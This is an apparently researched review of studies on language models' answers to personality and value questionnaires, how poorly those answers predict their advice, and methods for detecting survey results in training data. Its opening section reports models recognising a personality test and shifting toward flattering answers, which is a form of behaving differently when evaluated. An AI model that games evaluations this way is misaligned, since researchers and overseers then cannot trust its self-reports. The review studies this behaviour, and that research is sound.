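A model can bias its own scores on a questionnaire it doesn't remember if it recognizes what kind of test it is taking and which answers look good. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding in people, and it is a familiar problem in job applications.

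Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested for this bias by varying how many items a model saw at once. They gave models from 2023 and early 2024 a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of one to 20 items, with a new conversation for each batch. GPT-4's answers became more flattering as the batches grew. Between single items and batches of 20, its extraversion score rose from 3.00 to 3.74 on the five-point scale, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average change across all five traits was 1.20 human standard deviations, roughly the distance from an average person to one who outscores 88% of the population. Between single items and batches of ten, the change was 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3 but only 0.18 for Llama 2.

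Larger batches also put more of a model's earlier answers in its context, and it might simply keep giving similar ones. Two results suggest that recognising the test also matters. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five items more than 90% of the time. When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey, its answers to items asked one at a time shifted about as much as they did in batches of five.

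Paraphrasing the items left the bias about as large, so the models were not just reciting stored answers to particular sentences. When every item was reverse-coded, the change fell by about half, to 0.54 standard deviations. A habit of agreeing would push scores on reversed items in the unflattering direction, so it may account for some of the change but not all of it.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, looked for a questionnaire format that makes flattering answers harder. They gave nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families 50 invented personas with known Big Five profiles. Each model answered the questionnaire twice as each persona, once with instructions to answer honestly and once to make the best possible impression. They measured the size of the shift as the average change divided by the standard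 deviation of the changes across personas. On ordinary rating scales, all nine models' scores moved in the flattering direction on all five traits, and all 45 changes were statistically significant.

They then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs. The two statements in a pair measured different traits but were about equally flattering, and the model had to say which fitted the persona better. Somebody who has to choose between "kind" and "well organised" cannot claim both. In this format only four of the 45 changes were significant. The answers matched the personas' true profiles somewhat less well, though the paired version also collected only half as many answers.

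This experiment again shows what models can do when instructed. Salecha and colleagues' results are more relevant to ordinary use because they didn't ask the models to make a good impression.

Post-training appears to contribute to the flattering profile. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025; a different Han) compared six small models before and after post-training. On self-report questionnaires, the post-trained versions scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. Models encounter published questionnaires mostly in pre-training, so memory of them is an unlikely cause of this difference. Some of the difference could be noise, because the pre-trained models answered more erratically and random answers pull an average towards the middle of the scale.

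### Questionnaires compared with replies to real requests

If a model's questionnaire score described a general tendency, the same tendency should appear when the model answers ordinary users. Song and colleagues tested this in their main experiment on eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. They used an existing collection of 104 real requests from chatbot logs, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, with five possible replies to each. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how close these replies were to their own thinking and filled in short value and personality questionnaires. A reply counted as expressing benevolence, for example, if people who scored high on benevolence tended to identify with it.

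Song and colleagues did not ask the models which reply they preferred. They calculated how likely each model was to produce it:

score(c) = (1/|S_c|) Σₛ (1/|R_c,s|) Σᵣ log P(r | s)

Here c is a value or trait, S_c is the set of requests with at least one reply that expresses c, and R_c,s is the set of replies to request s that express it. P(r | s) is the probability that the model would write reply r word for word when given request s. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities within each request, then across requests.

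The questionnaires and the replies ranked a model's values quite differently. The rank correlation between the PVQ-40 and a shorter version of the same questionnaire was 0.74, but between the PVQ-40 and the replies it was 0.31. For the Big Five, the correlation was 0.77 between two questionnaires and 0.26 between the BFI-44 and the replies. In people, the questionnaires did predict which replies somebody would identify with, so the two methods measure related things.

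Song and colleagues also checked whether items for the same value got similar scores. On the PVQ-40, the value behind an item explained 53% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with 23% for randomly shuffled labels. In the replies it explained no more than chance. The consistency on questionnaires, which other researchers had taken as a sign of stable dispositions, could come from models noticing what an item measures. The BFI-44 results support this explanation, since the explained share fell from 49% to 24% when the items were rewritten. On the PVQ-40 it fell from 53% to 43%, but the drop varied too much across models to be conclusive.

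The contrast is smaller than these percentages suggest, because the pattern in the replies is weak even in people. When Song and colleagues used human ratings instead of the models' probabilities, the value behind a reply explained only about 8% of the variation, versus 2% by chance. Their method also compares a few prepared replies, and a model writing its own reply might produce something else.

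In a part of the experiment that bears directly on synthetic respondents, Song and colleagues told seven of the models to answer as a member of one of eight groups, such as people aged 20 to 39 or people on the political right. They compared the resulting changes in the models' value scores with real group differences in the European Social Survey. On the PVQ-40, the changes were in the same direction as the human differences for 62 of 80 combinations of group and value. In the replies to real requests, they matched for 40 of 80, the number expected by chance.

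So a model told to answer as an old person can give a typical old person's answers to a questionnaire and then advise users in a way that has no recognisable connection with old people's values. It is obvious which stereotype applies to an item about respecting tradition, but not to a request for advice on a quarrel with a flatmate. The questionnaire answers fit group-level inference well. They also exaggerated the differences between groups. Relative to the spread among values, the changes on the PVQ-40 were more than three times as large as the human differences. However, the European Social Survey contains people's answers to a value questionnaire but not their replies to requests for advice, so nobody knows how much old and young people would differ in the advice they give.

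### Do the scores predict what a model advises?

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared models' value scores on the same questionnaire, the PVQ-40, with the values expressed in the actions they chose. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, on subjects from careers to marriage, and had two models write actions that each express one of Schwartz's ten values. Ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, then picked one of four actions at a time. The correlation between their questionnaire scores and the values in their choices was 0.32.

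Huang and colleagues are among the few who gave the same test to people. For the 47 Americans in their sample, the correlation was 0.41, not much higher than 0.32. People also contradict their questionnaire answers, and when a scenario came up a second time in the same session, they chose the same action in only 69% of cases. A correlation of 0.32 is poor support for using the PVQ-40 to predict a model's advice, but it isn't evidence of a defect peculiar to models.

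The models differed from people far more in how little they varied from one another. Any two of the ten models had almost identical value profiles in the scenarios, with correlations of 0.99 or 1.00, whether their developers were American or Chinese. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Yet the models' average profile correlated at 0.99 with the people's, another case in which matching averages hide the models' lack of individual differences.

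In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tied the questionnaire more closely to the behaviour. They rewrote personality items as statements about advice. For example, an item about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a recommendation to do so. From 155 such statements they derived 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. They then compared 25 models' agreement with the statements to the actions the models recommended, using only dilemmas on which people were divided.

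All 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the dilemmas. This comparison depends on which dilemmas the researchers included, since harsher ones might have made every model look cautious. Ranking the models avoids this problem because they all faced the same dilemmas, but their self-descriptions often didn't predict which models would recommend acting on the trait more than others.

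American and Chinese models were nearly identical in Huang's scenarios, which seems to conflict with the results of *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026). Negru and colleagues replaced Hofstede's items with 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as a proposal to ban unpaid internships, and asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed. The American models leaned towards American scores on all six of Hofstede's dimensions, and the Chinese models leaned towards Chinese ones. But this comparison included only the statements on which the two groups of models had disagreed, which makes the differences look larger than they are over the whole set. Models from the same four families had also supplied the labels that link each statement to a dimension. The two studies are compatible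 if American and Chinese models agree on most questions and differ in a culturally typical way on a few.

### Would a better questionnaire help?

The tests may fail because they were made for people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examines tests of sexism, racism and morality. It points out that the usual methods for validating a questionnaire rely on differences among many respondents, whereas researchers tend to treat a model as one individual. It recommends tests that resemble the tasks people give to models.

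*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces a questionnaire of 300 items about chatbot behavior, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers grouped into five stable traits. The models then responded to 20 ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses for the same traits. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it much more guarded.

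Noise in the ratings can't explain this, because ratings by other models agreed with the human ones at 0.51. Self-description and behaviour agreed somewhat only on wordiness, at 0.40, and with 25 models even that figure is uncertain. The items were new, so no model could have memorised them or their scoring key, yet the self-descriptions were still nearly useless. Memory of published questionnaires therefore cannot be the only reason a model's scores reflect its behaviour so poorly.

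More specific questions seem to help predict a model's behaviour, with a caveat. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues found that only about 24% of the links between a model's traits and its behaviour in psychological tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction known from people, where chance would give 50%. The Big Five may be too general to predict behaviour in such tasks, since even in people such broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards the task they were about to do, for example whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game with penalties.

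When the questions and the task were part of one conversation, the models' answers predicted their behaviour about as well as people's answers do. The average correlation over three tasks was 0.40, while Big Five scores did not predict behaviour. With a fourth task, on stereotypes, included, correlations for individual models ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the stereotype task, models showed more bias in the runs where they had declared a stronger intention to avoid it.

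But a model can see its earlier answers within a conversation. When Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questions and the task in separate conversations, the relation collapsed for most models. It disappeared for sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion, and survived mainly for behaviour that training had fixed firmly, such as stereotyping. A researcher who gives a synthetic respondent a value questionnaire and then asks in the same conversation how it would act may therefore conclude that the model is simulating a coherent person, when it has only stayed consistent with its earlier answers.

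## Can researchers detect whether survey results were in the training data?

A model's training text may include every item of a questionnaire but not how people answered it. The model can recall that 34% of Germans trust people they meet for the first time only if that text included the figure or something close to it. How researchers can check this depends on whether the developer gives them access to the training text, the probabilities the model assigns to words, or only the model's replies.

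### Searching the training text

Researchers can search a training corpus if the developer publishes it, but developers of leading models rarely do. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination. They also looked up the ten models that led a public ranking in October 2024 and found no disclosed training corpus for any of them.

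With an open model, researchers can search the training data for survey results, and the best search terms depend on the form of the result. For a paper's headline finding, they can search for its key phrase and the authors' names. A single number from a results table, such as "34", is too common to search for alone, so they have to look for several of the table's figures close together, along with the country names. For a raw survey file, the best search terms are unusual variable names and rare combinations of values.

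Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, used such clues to examine Tabula-8B, a model trained on about 4 million tables. In one test, it predicted whether women were in the labour force with 99.6% accuracy, using details such as the number of young children and the husband's working hours. All 753 rows of the test file were in the training tables, including the answers, although some column names differed slightly. Evidently a model that specialises in tables can learn from raw survey files, though an ordinary model may find this hard.

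A search that finds nothing is less informative. Tabula-8B also had to name the weekday of recorded exercise sessions, and those records were not in its training tables. But when Gorla and Puduppully searched for one of the dates together with its weekday, they found 844 matches in unrelated tables, including a list of transit delays in Toronto. Similarly, a search for the World Values Survey's own table could find nothing even if dozens of news articles in the training data gave the German figure. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025), which searched training corpora for the texts of reading experiments, notes that matching sequences of words also misses passages with small differences in wording. For example, a search for "34% of Germans" would miss "about a third of people in Germany".

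Some researchers argue from plausibility instead of searching the training data. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that World Values Survey data probably did not leak into Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the data are scattered over files that don't look like valuable text. The models also predicted World Values Survey answers about as well as answers from an American and a German survey whose data came out in 2025, after the release of Llama 3.1. This comparison is the better argument, and it suggests that the models had no special advantage from memorised rows. But it is weak evidence against recall of published findings, because the American survey has run since 1972 and the results of earlier rounds could have helped the models predict the new data too.

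### Membership inference

If the weights of a model are public, researchers can calculate how probable it considers any text, even when its training data are secret. Membership inference uses such signals to estimate whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest rule counts a text x as seen if its probability exceeds a threshold ξ:

P(x) ≥ ξ

This rule is unreliable for plain sentences full of common words, which are probable whether or not the model has seen them. One refinement considers only the least probable words, on the assumption that an unseen text contains more words the model rates as very unlikely. Another compares the text with a slightly altered version. For a headline finding or a result table, a researcher could compare "34% of Germans" with the same sentence containing 31%, 33% or 37%, and repeat this for every country. A model that had only a general idea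 of German attitudes would be unlikely to consistently rate the exact figure as more probable than the others.

A raw survey file allows a neater test, based on a method in Fu and colleagues' review. The order of respondents in a file is often arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than any other. The researcher removes serial numbers and anything else that reveals the order, then compares the probability the model assigns to the published order with those it assigns to 99 random shuffles. If the model had never seen the file, the published order would have the highest probability in only 1 of 100 tests on average.

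Membership inference, which tests whether a text was in a model's training data, works poorly on pre-training data, which matter most here. Fu and colleagues tested three of its common assumptions about texts seen in training: that models assign them higher probability, can reproduce some of their words, and predict their continuations with more certainty. They took up to 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts from the same source and calculated the AUC, the probability that a random seen text scores higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. On pre-training data for Pythia and OLMo-2, two open model families, the average AUC in the sources they report in detail ranged from 49% to 53%. On one medical dataset used for fine-tuning (additional training on a smaller set of examples), the best measure reached 99%.

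The difference probably comes from the amount of text. These models went through their huge pre-training corpora only once or twice, which leaves little trace of any one document. A survey report that a model processed once in pre-training would therefore be almost undetectable with these methods. The methods can also give false alarms. When Fu and colleagues took the seen and unseen texts from different fields, the scores mainly reflected the field. Comparing old survey reports with new ones could cause the same problem, because survey topics and wording change over time.

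### CoDeC: confidence with and without examples

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, test whether a whole collection of texts, rather than a single text, was in the training data. Examples in a prompt usually help a model predict similar text, and their method, CoDeC, relies on this. If the model was trained on the collection, examples from it add no new information and can disrupt the model's recall.

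For each text x in the collection, the researcher first calculates ℓ(x), the average logarithm of the probabilities that the model gives to its successive words or word fragments. The second step puts one or more other texts from the collection in front of x and repeats the calculation. The difference is

Δ(x) = ℓ(x | examples) − ℓ(x)

and the contamination score of a collection D with N texts is the share for which the examples reduced the model's confidence:

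S(D) = (1/N) Σ I( Δ(xᵢ) < 0 )

where I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. To use CoDeC on a result table, a researcher could turn each row into a sentence about one country. Suppose the sentence about Germany has an average of −2.0 alone and −1.4 after the sentence about Sweden. Then Δ is +0.6, and Germany does not count towards contamination. If the averages were −0.8 and −0.9, Δ would be −0.1, and it would count. Rows of a raw file would work the same way. A single headline finding would not, because the score describes a collection. About 100 texts are enough for a stable result.

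Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. Its AUC for telling seen from unseen datasets was 99.9%, compared with 76% to 90% for three older methods. But the seen datasets came from the models' training corpora and included scientific papers, while the unseen ones were newer benchmarks, news and websites. Fu and colleagues found that such differences can make a method look better than it is. A second experiment avoids this problem by following the same dataset before and after training. Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on both seen and unseen datasets, and the CoDeC score of the dataset used for fine-tuning rose above 90% every time.

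The score can also be high for text that only resembles the training data. During the training of OLMo 7B, the scores of its training datasets rose sharply within the first 2% of the training steps and then hardly changed. The model had not yet been trained on most of that text, so the early rise must have come from familiarity with the kind of text. Similarly, after a model was fine-tuned on some questions from the exam collection MMLU, the scores were also high for other MMLU questions it had never seen. A model with a high score on the 2022 survey results might therefore have seen only the 2017 results in the same format.

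Zawalski and colleagues recommend treating CoDeC scores above 80% as a warning that a dataset may have been in the training data, and comparing several models on the same dataset. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but very varied ones can reach 60%. In their tests of more than 40 recent models on common benchmarks, most scores were well below 80%. Researchers can't use CoDeC on a closed model if they can't see the probabilities it assigns to input text.

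### Asking the model

Completion tests, which check whether a model can continue a text exactly, need only the model's replies. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives an example from a set of school mathematics problems. If a model continues "Jerica is" with exactly "twice Louis' age", it has very probably memorised the problem. The same test works on data files. In *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), a model received the first rows of a file on people's ages, jobs and incomes, cut off mid-word in the last row. It finished the word and added further rows, each containing a five- or six-digit number that nobody could guess. For a result table, a researcher could supply the first ten countries and ask for the next ten.

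Researchers can test whether a model recalls a paper's headline finding by naming the paper and asking for the result. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, a study preregistered in June 2026. They mainly had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse the data behind 180 papers in psychology, economics and political science from 2009 to 2018. To test whether it could already recall the results, they separately gave it each paper's reference and main claim, without the data. They asked it to say whether it knew the paper and, if so, to report the finding, the direction of the effect and the main test statistic. They told it not to guess and to write "unknown" where necessary.

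The model reported recalling 14 of the 180 papers, but none of the effect sizes it gave was within 0.20 of the original in Cohen's d. It therefore probably could not state the results of ordinary social science papers on request. Recalled numbers are also less likely to explain the results of the main study, in which the model's own analyses came within 0.05 of the original effect for 24% of papers and reached the same conclusion for 80%.

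The failure is only weak evidence that the model didn't know the findings. Holtdirk and colleagues don't report how many of the 14 papers came with a usable number. Even if all 14 did, a model with a 10% chance of being right about each would miss every one in 23% of such tests (0.9¹⁴ = 0.23). The model also had to know a test statistic, from which the researchers would calculate the effect size, so it would fail if it remembered only that a treatment had raised donations by 12%. The instruction not to guess may also have suppressed vague but correct memories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to write out questionnaire items but could fill in most of their missing words, so a model can fail one probe of material it knows.

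A model can also shift its simulated answers in the right direction without recalling an effect size, for example by recalling only that conservatives scored higher than liberals on an item. Holtdirk and colleagues asked for the direction of each effect but scored only the size. They acknowledge that exposure to a paper could help a model in subtler ways, such as interpreting the claim or writing suitable code. The papers they tested are also a poor guide to famous surveys, whose figures appear in far more places than an average article's test statistic.

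Simulated answers can hint at whether a model used published results. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 participants in the 2022 US General Social Survey had answered two questions on vaccines. Of these people, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe, but GPT-5.4-mini predicted this answer for 0% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 5% and Gemini 3 Flash for 1%. A model that drew on the survey's percentages is unlikely to have so rarely predicted an answer that a quarter of people gave. The models may still have known the distribution without using it when answering as individuals, but that would not affect whether the simulation relied on recall.

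A model's claim to remember something also needs checking. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) questioned models about 100 past events from the prediction market Kalshi, all from before their training cutoffs. Asked for the number-one song of a week in July 2023, one model correctly named the song and the one it had replaced but got the dates wrong. GPT-5's claimed memories of economic and political events, however, were all correct. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that confidently wrong memories, rather than missing ones, accounted for most of the disagreement between models' forecasts and prediction markets. A model with a vague memory of survey results could similarly assign the right percentage to the wrong country or year.

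A better probe would show whether recall actually improves the answers. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) does this for company forecasts. It asks the model about the actual outcome and adds the probabilities of the two definite answers:

P(known) = P(up) + P(down)

It then tests whether the model's forecasts are more closely related to the outcomes when P(known) is higher. For Llama 3.3 70B, P(known) fell sharply in the year after its December 2023 cutoff, and its link with accuracy disappeared. For a value test, a researcher could ask the model whether trust rose or fell between two surveys, then check whether the synthetic sample is more accurate on questions with high P(known). This requires the model's word probabilities, but only for a one-word answer.

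### Does accuracy fall after the cutoff?

A model cannot recall results from after its training cutoff, so *Survey Response Generation* (2025) added a survey on the 2025 German election to its older data, which might have leaked into the training data. A sudden fall in accuracy at the cutoff can also suggest that a model recalled earlier results, but Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) show in *Test of Time* that the fall can appear or disappear depending on how researchers phrase the questions.

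Researchers collected mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025, a period that included the training cutoffs of all eight models in their main test. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from these papers into 1,643 multi-step problems. On average, the models were 2.2 percentage points more accurate on problems from after their cutoffs, perhaps because the later papers were easier.

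Zhang and colleagues then gave models a simpler task, filling in words missing from the abstracts of papers from the same source. On one set of papers, accuracy was 3.5 to 5.3 points lower after the cutoff for three models. On another set, it was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower, small enough to be noise. Filling in a word also takes a different skill from solving a problem, but rephrasing had an effect even when the underlying task stayed the same. On a well-known set of programming problems, accuracy had clearly fallen after the cutoff, but the fall largely vanished when o4-mini rewrote the problem descriptions without changing the solutions. On questions about news from Wikipedia, rewriting reduced GPT-4o-mini's fall from 7.6 to 5.0 points and turned GPT-4's 1.0-point fall into a 2.8-point rise.

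To trace the cause, they used influence functions, which estimate how much a training document contributed to an answer. In slightly simplified notation, the influence of document z is

Influence(z) ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λ)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer given the question, and L is the model's error in predicting the document. Each ∇ is a gradient, the direction of weight change that would increase that quantity fastest. Because training reduces the error, the minus sign makes the influence positive if training on z would make the answer more probable. G corrects for the model being more sensitive to some weight changes than to others, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable.

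The test used 40 papers that were certainly in the training data of OLMo2-7B-Instruct, mixed with other training documents to make 10,000. When the question was an abstract with missing words, its source paper ranked first in 77.5% of cases and in the top three in all of them. For the problems that o4-mini had written, the figures were 17.5% and 25%. Zhang and colleagues interpret the first result as clear recall, but part of it could come from wording that the question shares with its source paper. The formula gives every document a value, whether or not the model trained on it, and tends to give a high value to a document that contains the question almost word for word.

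Persona prompts resemble the rewritten problems more than the abstracts, since the model has to predict how a Leipzig nurse would answer, not fill in a percentage missing from a table. Steady accuracy after the training cutoff would therefore not rule out contamination in a synthetic sample. Attitudes also usually change slowly, so a model that relies on old figures can still be accurate on new surveys. A war or a financial crisis, however, could shift attitudes and reduce the accuracy of a model that had never recalled any result.

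### Paraphrases and findings without a single source

Developers often try to keep test questions out of their training data by removing texts with matching sequences of words, but this misses paraphrases and independently written equivalents. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) calls this soft contamination and finds it widespread in the training data of Olmo 3, despite the developers' filters. In a sample of that data, every problem from one programming test had at least one equivalent, as did 76% of the problems from another.

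The study also found that training on such texts improves accuracy on new questions, but mainly on questions of the same type. After Olmo was fine-tuned on reworded versions of half the puzzles in a reasoning test, its accuracy on that half rose from 66% to about 86%. Accuracy rose just as much on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form, but hardly at all on a different set of detective puzzles. In a more realistic experiment, reworded puzzles made up only 5% of 10,000 training examples, but accuracy on the unseen half was still 11 points higher than after training without them.

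If survey results work the same way, a model that has read thousands of sentences about the percentage of some nation that trusts, fears or approves of something will get better at producing such percentages, including unpublished ones. The model would be inferring a result about a group rather than recalling a finding, and searching the training data for the new result could not reveal this. That might be enough for a researcher who only needs another estimate of the same type, but it would be little help to one who wants to know how the same people would behave outside a survey.

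Some findings have no single source to detect. For decades, textbooks, articles and news reports have repeated that Scandinavians trust strangers and that Americans are individualistic. Removing any one of these texts from the training data would change almost nothing in the model's answers, so a test for a single document could come out negative even though the model has learned the finding. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) assumes that memory can affect any test on past values of widely reported economic figures, so it has models predict figures before their release. The same assumption is sensible for famous survey results. Researchers can also ask the model for the national figure directly, as Doudkin did, to see whether it can produce the figure, whichever documents it learned from.

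## Do models playing a country's citizens know more than its published averages?

When a model can already state a country's average, having it play the country's citizens is useful only if that adds information the average lacks, such as how much people disagree.

Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025), in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, reported what looks like a success. In August 2023 they had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fill in a ten-item personality test 8,000 times, playing an adult from either the United States or South Korea. Half the tests were in English and half in Korean, with 1,000 for each combination of model, nationality and language. The test measures each Big Five trait with two items on a seven-point scale, so scores run from 2 to 14. GPT-3.5's answers were too inconsistent to interpret. GPT-4, answering in English as an American and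 in Korean as a Korean, gave the Koreans lower scores on all five traits, as in the published human data. (The test scores emotional stability, the reverse of neuroticism.)

The results for conscientiousness show how much depends on the choice of measure. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Conscientiousness | American | Korean | Raw gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, each in their own language | 10.80 (2.64) | 9.42 (2.31) | 1.38 | 0.56 |
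| GPT-4, each persona in its own language | 12.57 (0.75) | 11.57 (0.98) | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4, both personas in English | 12.57 (0.75) | 12.43 (0.79) | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4, both personas in Korean | 11.71 (1.09) | 11.57 (0.98) | 0.14 | 0.13 |

GPT-4's gap between the countries is more than a quarter smaller than the human one, yet its Cohen's d is about twice as large. This is because Cohen's d divides the gap by the shared standard deviation, which is 2.48 for people and 0.87 for GPT-4. GPT-4's d would be 0.40 if its gap were divided by the human standard deviation. Its answers varied this little even though Niszczota and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to its maximum.

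The last two rows separate nationality from language. Changing the persona from American to Korean lowers the score by 0.14 in either language. Changing the test from English to Korean lowers it by 0.86 for either persona. The two add up to the full gap of 1.00, so the language of the test accounts for 86% of it. The human data can't be split this way, because the Americans answered in English and the Koreans in Korean. Some of the human gap could therefore come from the translation too, although earlier researchers thought this unlikely.

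GPT-4's extraversion gap (0.44) is almost the same as the human gap (0.41), but only because two errors cancel out. When both personas answer in English, the gap is 1.14, nearly three times the human gap. It shrinks when the Korean persona answers in Korean only because GPT-4 gives more extraverted answers in Korean, whichever nationality it is playing.

### Did GPT-4 remember the answer?

Niszczota and colleagues discuss three explanations for their results. They favor the first, that the training text reflects how people in the two countries really behave. The second is that GPT-4 relies on stereotypes, but they doubt this because national stereotypes are usually inaccurate. The third is that training on human feedback pushed all the scores up, which would explain why both personas scored higher than real people.

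The paper doesn't consider whether GPT-4 was recalling published results. This is a surprising omission, since the two countries were chosen because earlier studies had found substantial personality differences between them. The test was preregistered, but that only fixed the analysis before GPT-4 answered, and the human results had already been public for years.

GPT-4 evidently didn't recite the published averages, since its scores were off by an average of 1.25 points for Americans and 1.85 for Koreans. It did get the direction of all five differences right, but it could have remembered those. Koreans score lower than Americans on every trait, so recalling that one fact, or generally tending to give Koreans lower scores, would be enough to get all five right.

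The sizes of the gaps are more informative. People from the two countries differ most in openness, by 2.30 points, and least in extraversion. When GPT-4 answered in English as people from both countries, so that only the nationality changed, its largest gap was in extraversion. This fits the stereotype that Koreans are reserved better than it fits recall of the human results.

### Language moves the answers, but where to?

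Bulté and Rigouts Terryn compared the effects of language and nationality on a larger scale in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025). They put 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey to ten models, including GPT-4o, Llama and DeepSeek, in 11 languages that each stood for one country. They correlated the models' scores on Hofstede's six dimensions with the 11 countries' published scores. The average correlation was 0.10 when only the language changed, 0.28 when the prompt also named the nationality, and highest, at 0.53, when an English prompt named the nationality.

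So the language of a prompt can change a model's answers a good deal without bringing them closer to the answers of people who speak that language. Prompting GPT-4 in Korean happened to move its conscientiousness scores in the right direction but moved its extraversion scores in the wrong one.

The correlations for English prompts are suspiciously high on some dimensions: 0.78 for individualism, 0.66 for indulgence and 0.62 for power distance. The real people in Gerlach and Eriksson's study matched Hofstede's scores far less well, with correlations below 0.3. The choice of countries may explain part of the difference, since a high correlation is easier to get with 11 countries as different as the Netherlands and Iran. But a natural explanation is that the models recall either the scores themselves or the picture of national character that Hofstede's books made popular. Recall would also explain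 why English prompts worked best, if the models' training text discussed Hofstede mainly in English, though models often perform better in English anyway.

Some replies were caricatures. When asked about an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories, with stops for craft beer. Llama, playing a Russian, began several answers with "Comrade". The models' answers also stayed close to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, whatever nationality the prompts named.

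### Forecasting a country's answers

If a model's knowledge of a country is knowledge about a group, it may do better when asked about the group than when asked to play a member. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested this in July 2026 with 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 countries. One prompt told the model to answer as if it were from the country. Another asked how it thought someone from there would answer. They measured how far naming the country moved the model towards its people:

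alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

B is the model's answer in English when the prompt names no country, R is its answer when the prompt names the country, and H is the distribution of human answers. For questions with ordered options, the distance d is the average number of steps between the model's answer and the human answers, divided by the largest possible number of steps. A positive result means the model's answer was closer to the human answers when the prompt named the country.

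| Model | Playing a citizen | Forecasting a citizen's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

Three of the four models came closer to the human answers when forecasting them than when playing citizens, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini did so in every country. The gains are small. GPT-5.4 was 0.34 away from the human answers when playing citizens and 0.27 away when forecasting. Gemini refused more questions when forecasting, so its two figures cover somewhat different questions.

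The measure favours forecasting a typical answer over simulating a citizen, because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer from the model with the answers of a whole population. In the German data on trusting strangers, a model that gives the most common answer, "not very much", has a distance of 0.17, because about half of Germans chose something else. A perfect simulation of one randomly chosen German would sometimes answer "somewhat" or "not at all", and its average distance would be 0.24. The comparison shows that asking for a forecast is a better way to get a typical answer, which agrees with what Doudkin and Grief-Albert and colleagues found for American surveys.

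Naming the country improved the models' answers most on religion, such as the importance of God, and least on trust in institutions and views on democracy. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the unusually high trust in China. The answers on all these topics come from the same survey and appear in the same tables, so a model that had memorised those tables should reproduce them about equally well. The uneven results suggest that the models relied on what people commonly write about a country, since people have written far more about Jordanians being religious than about how many of them trust the civil service. Those texts could include famous findings about religion, so the models may still have recalled individual results.

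Naming the country helped little for Great Britain, Canada and the United States. This is weaker evidence against recall than it seems, because the models' default answers were already fairly Western and so had less room to improve.

### How training narrows the range of answers

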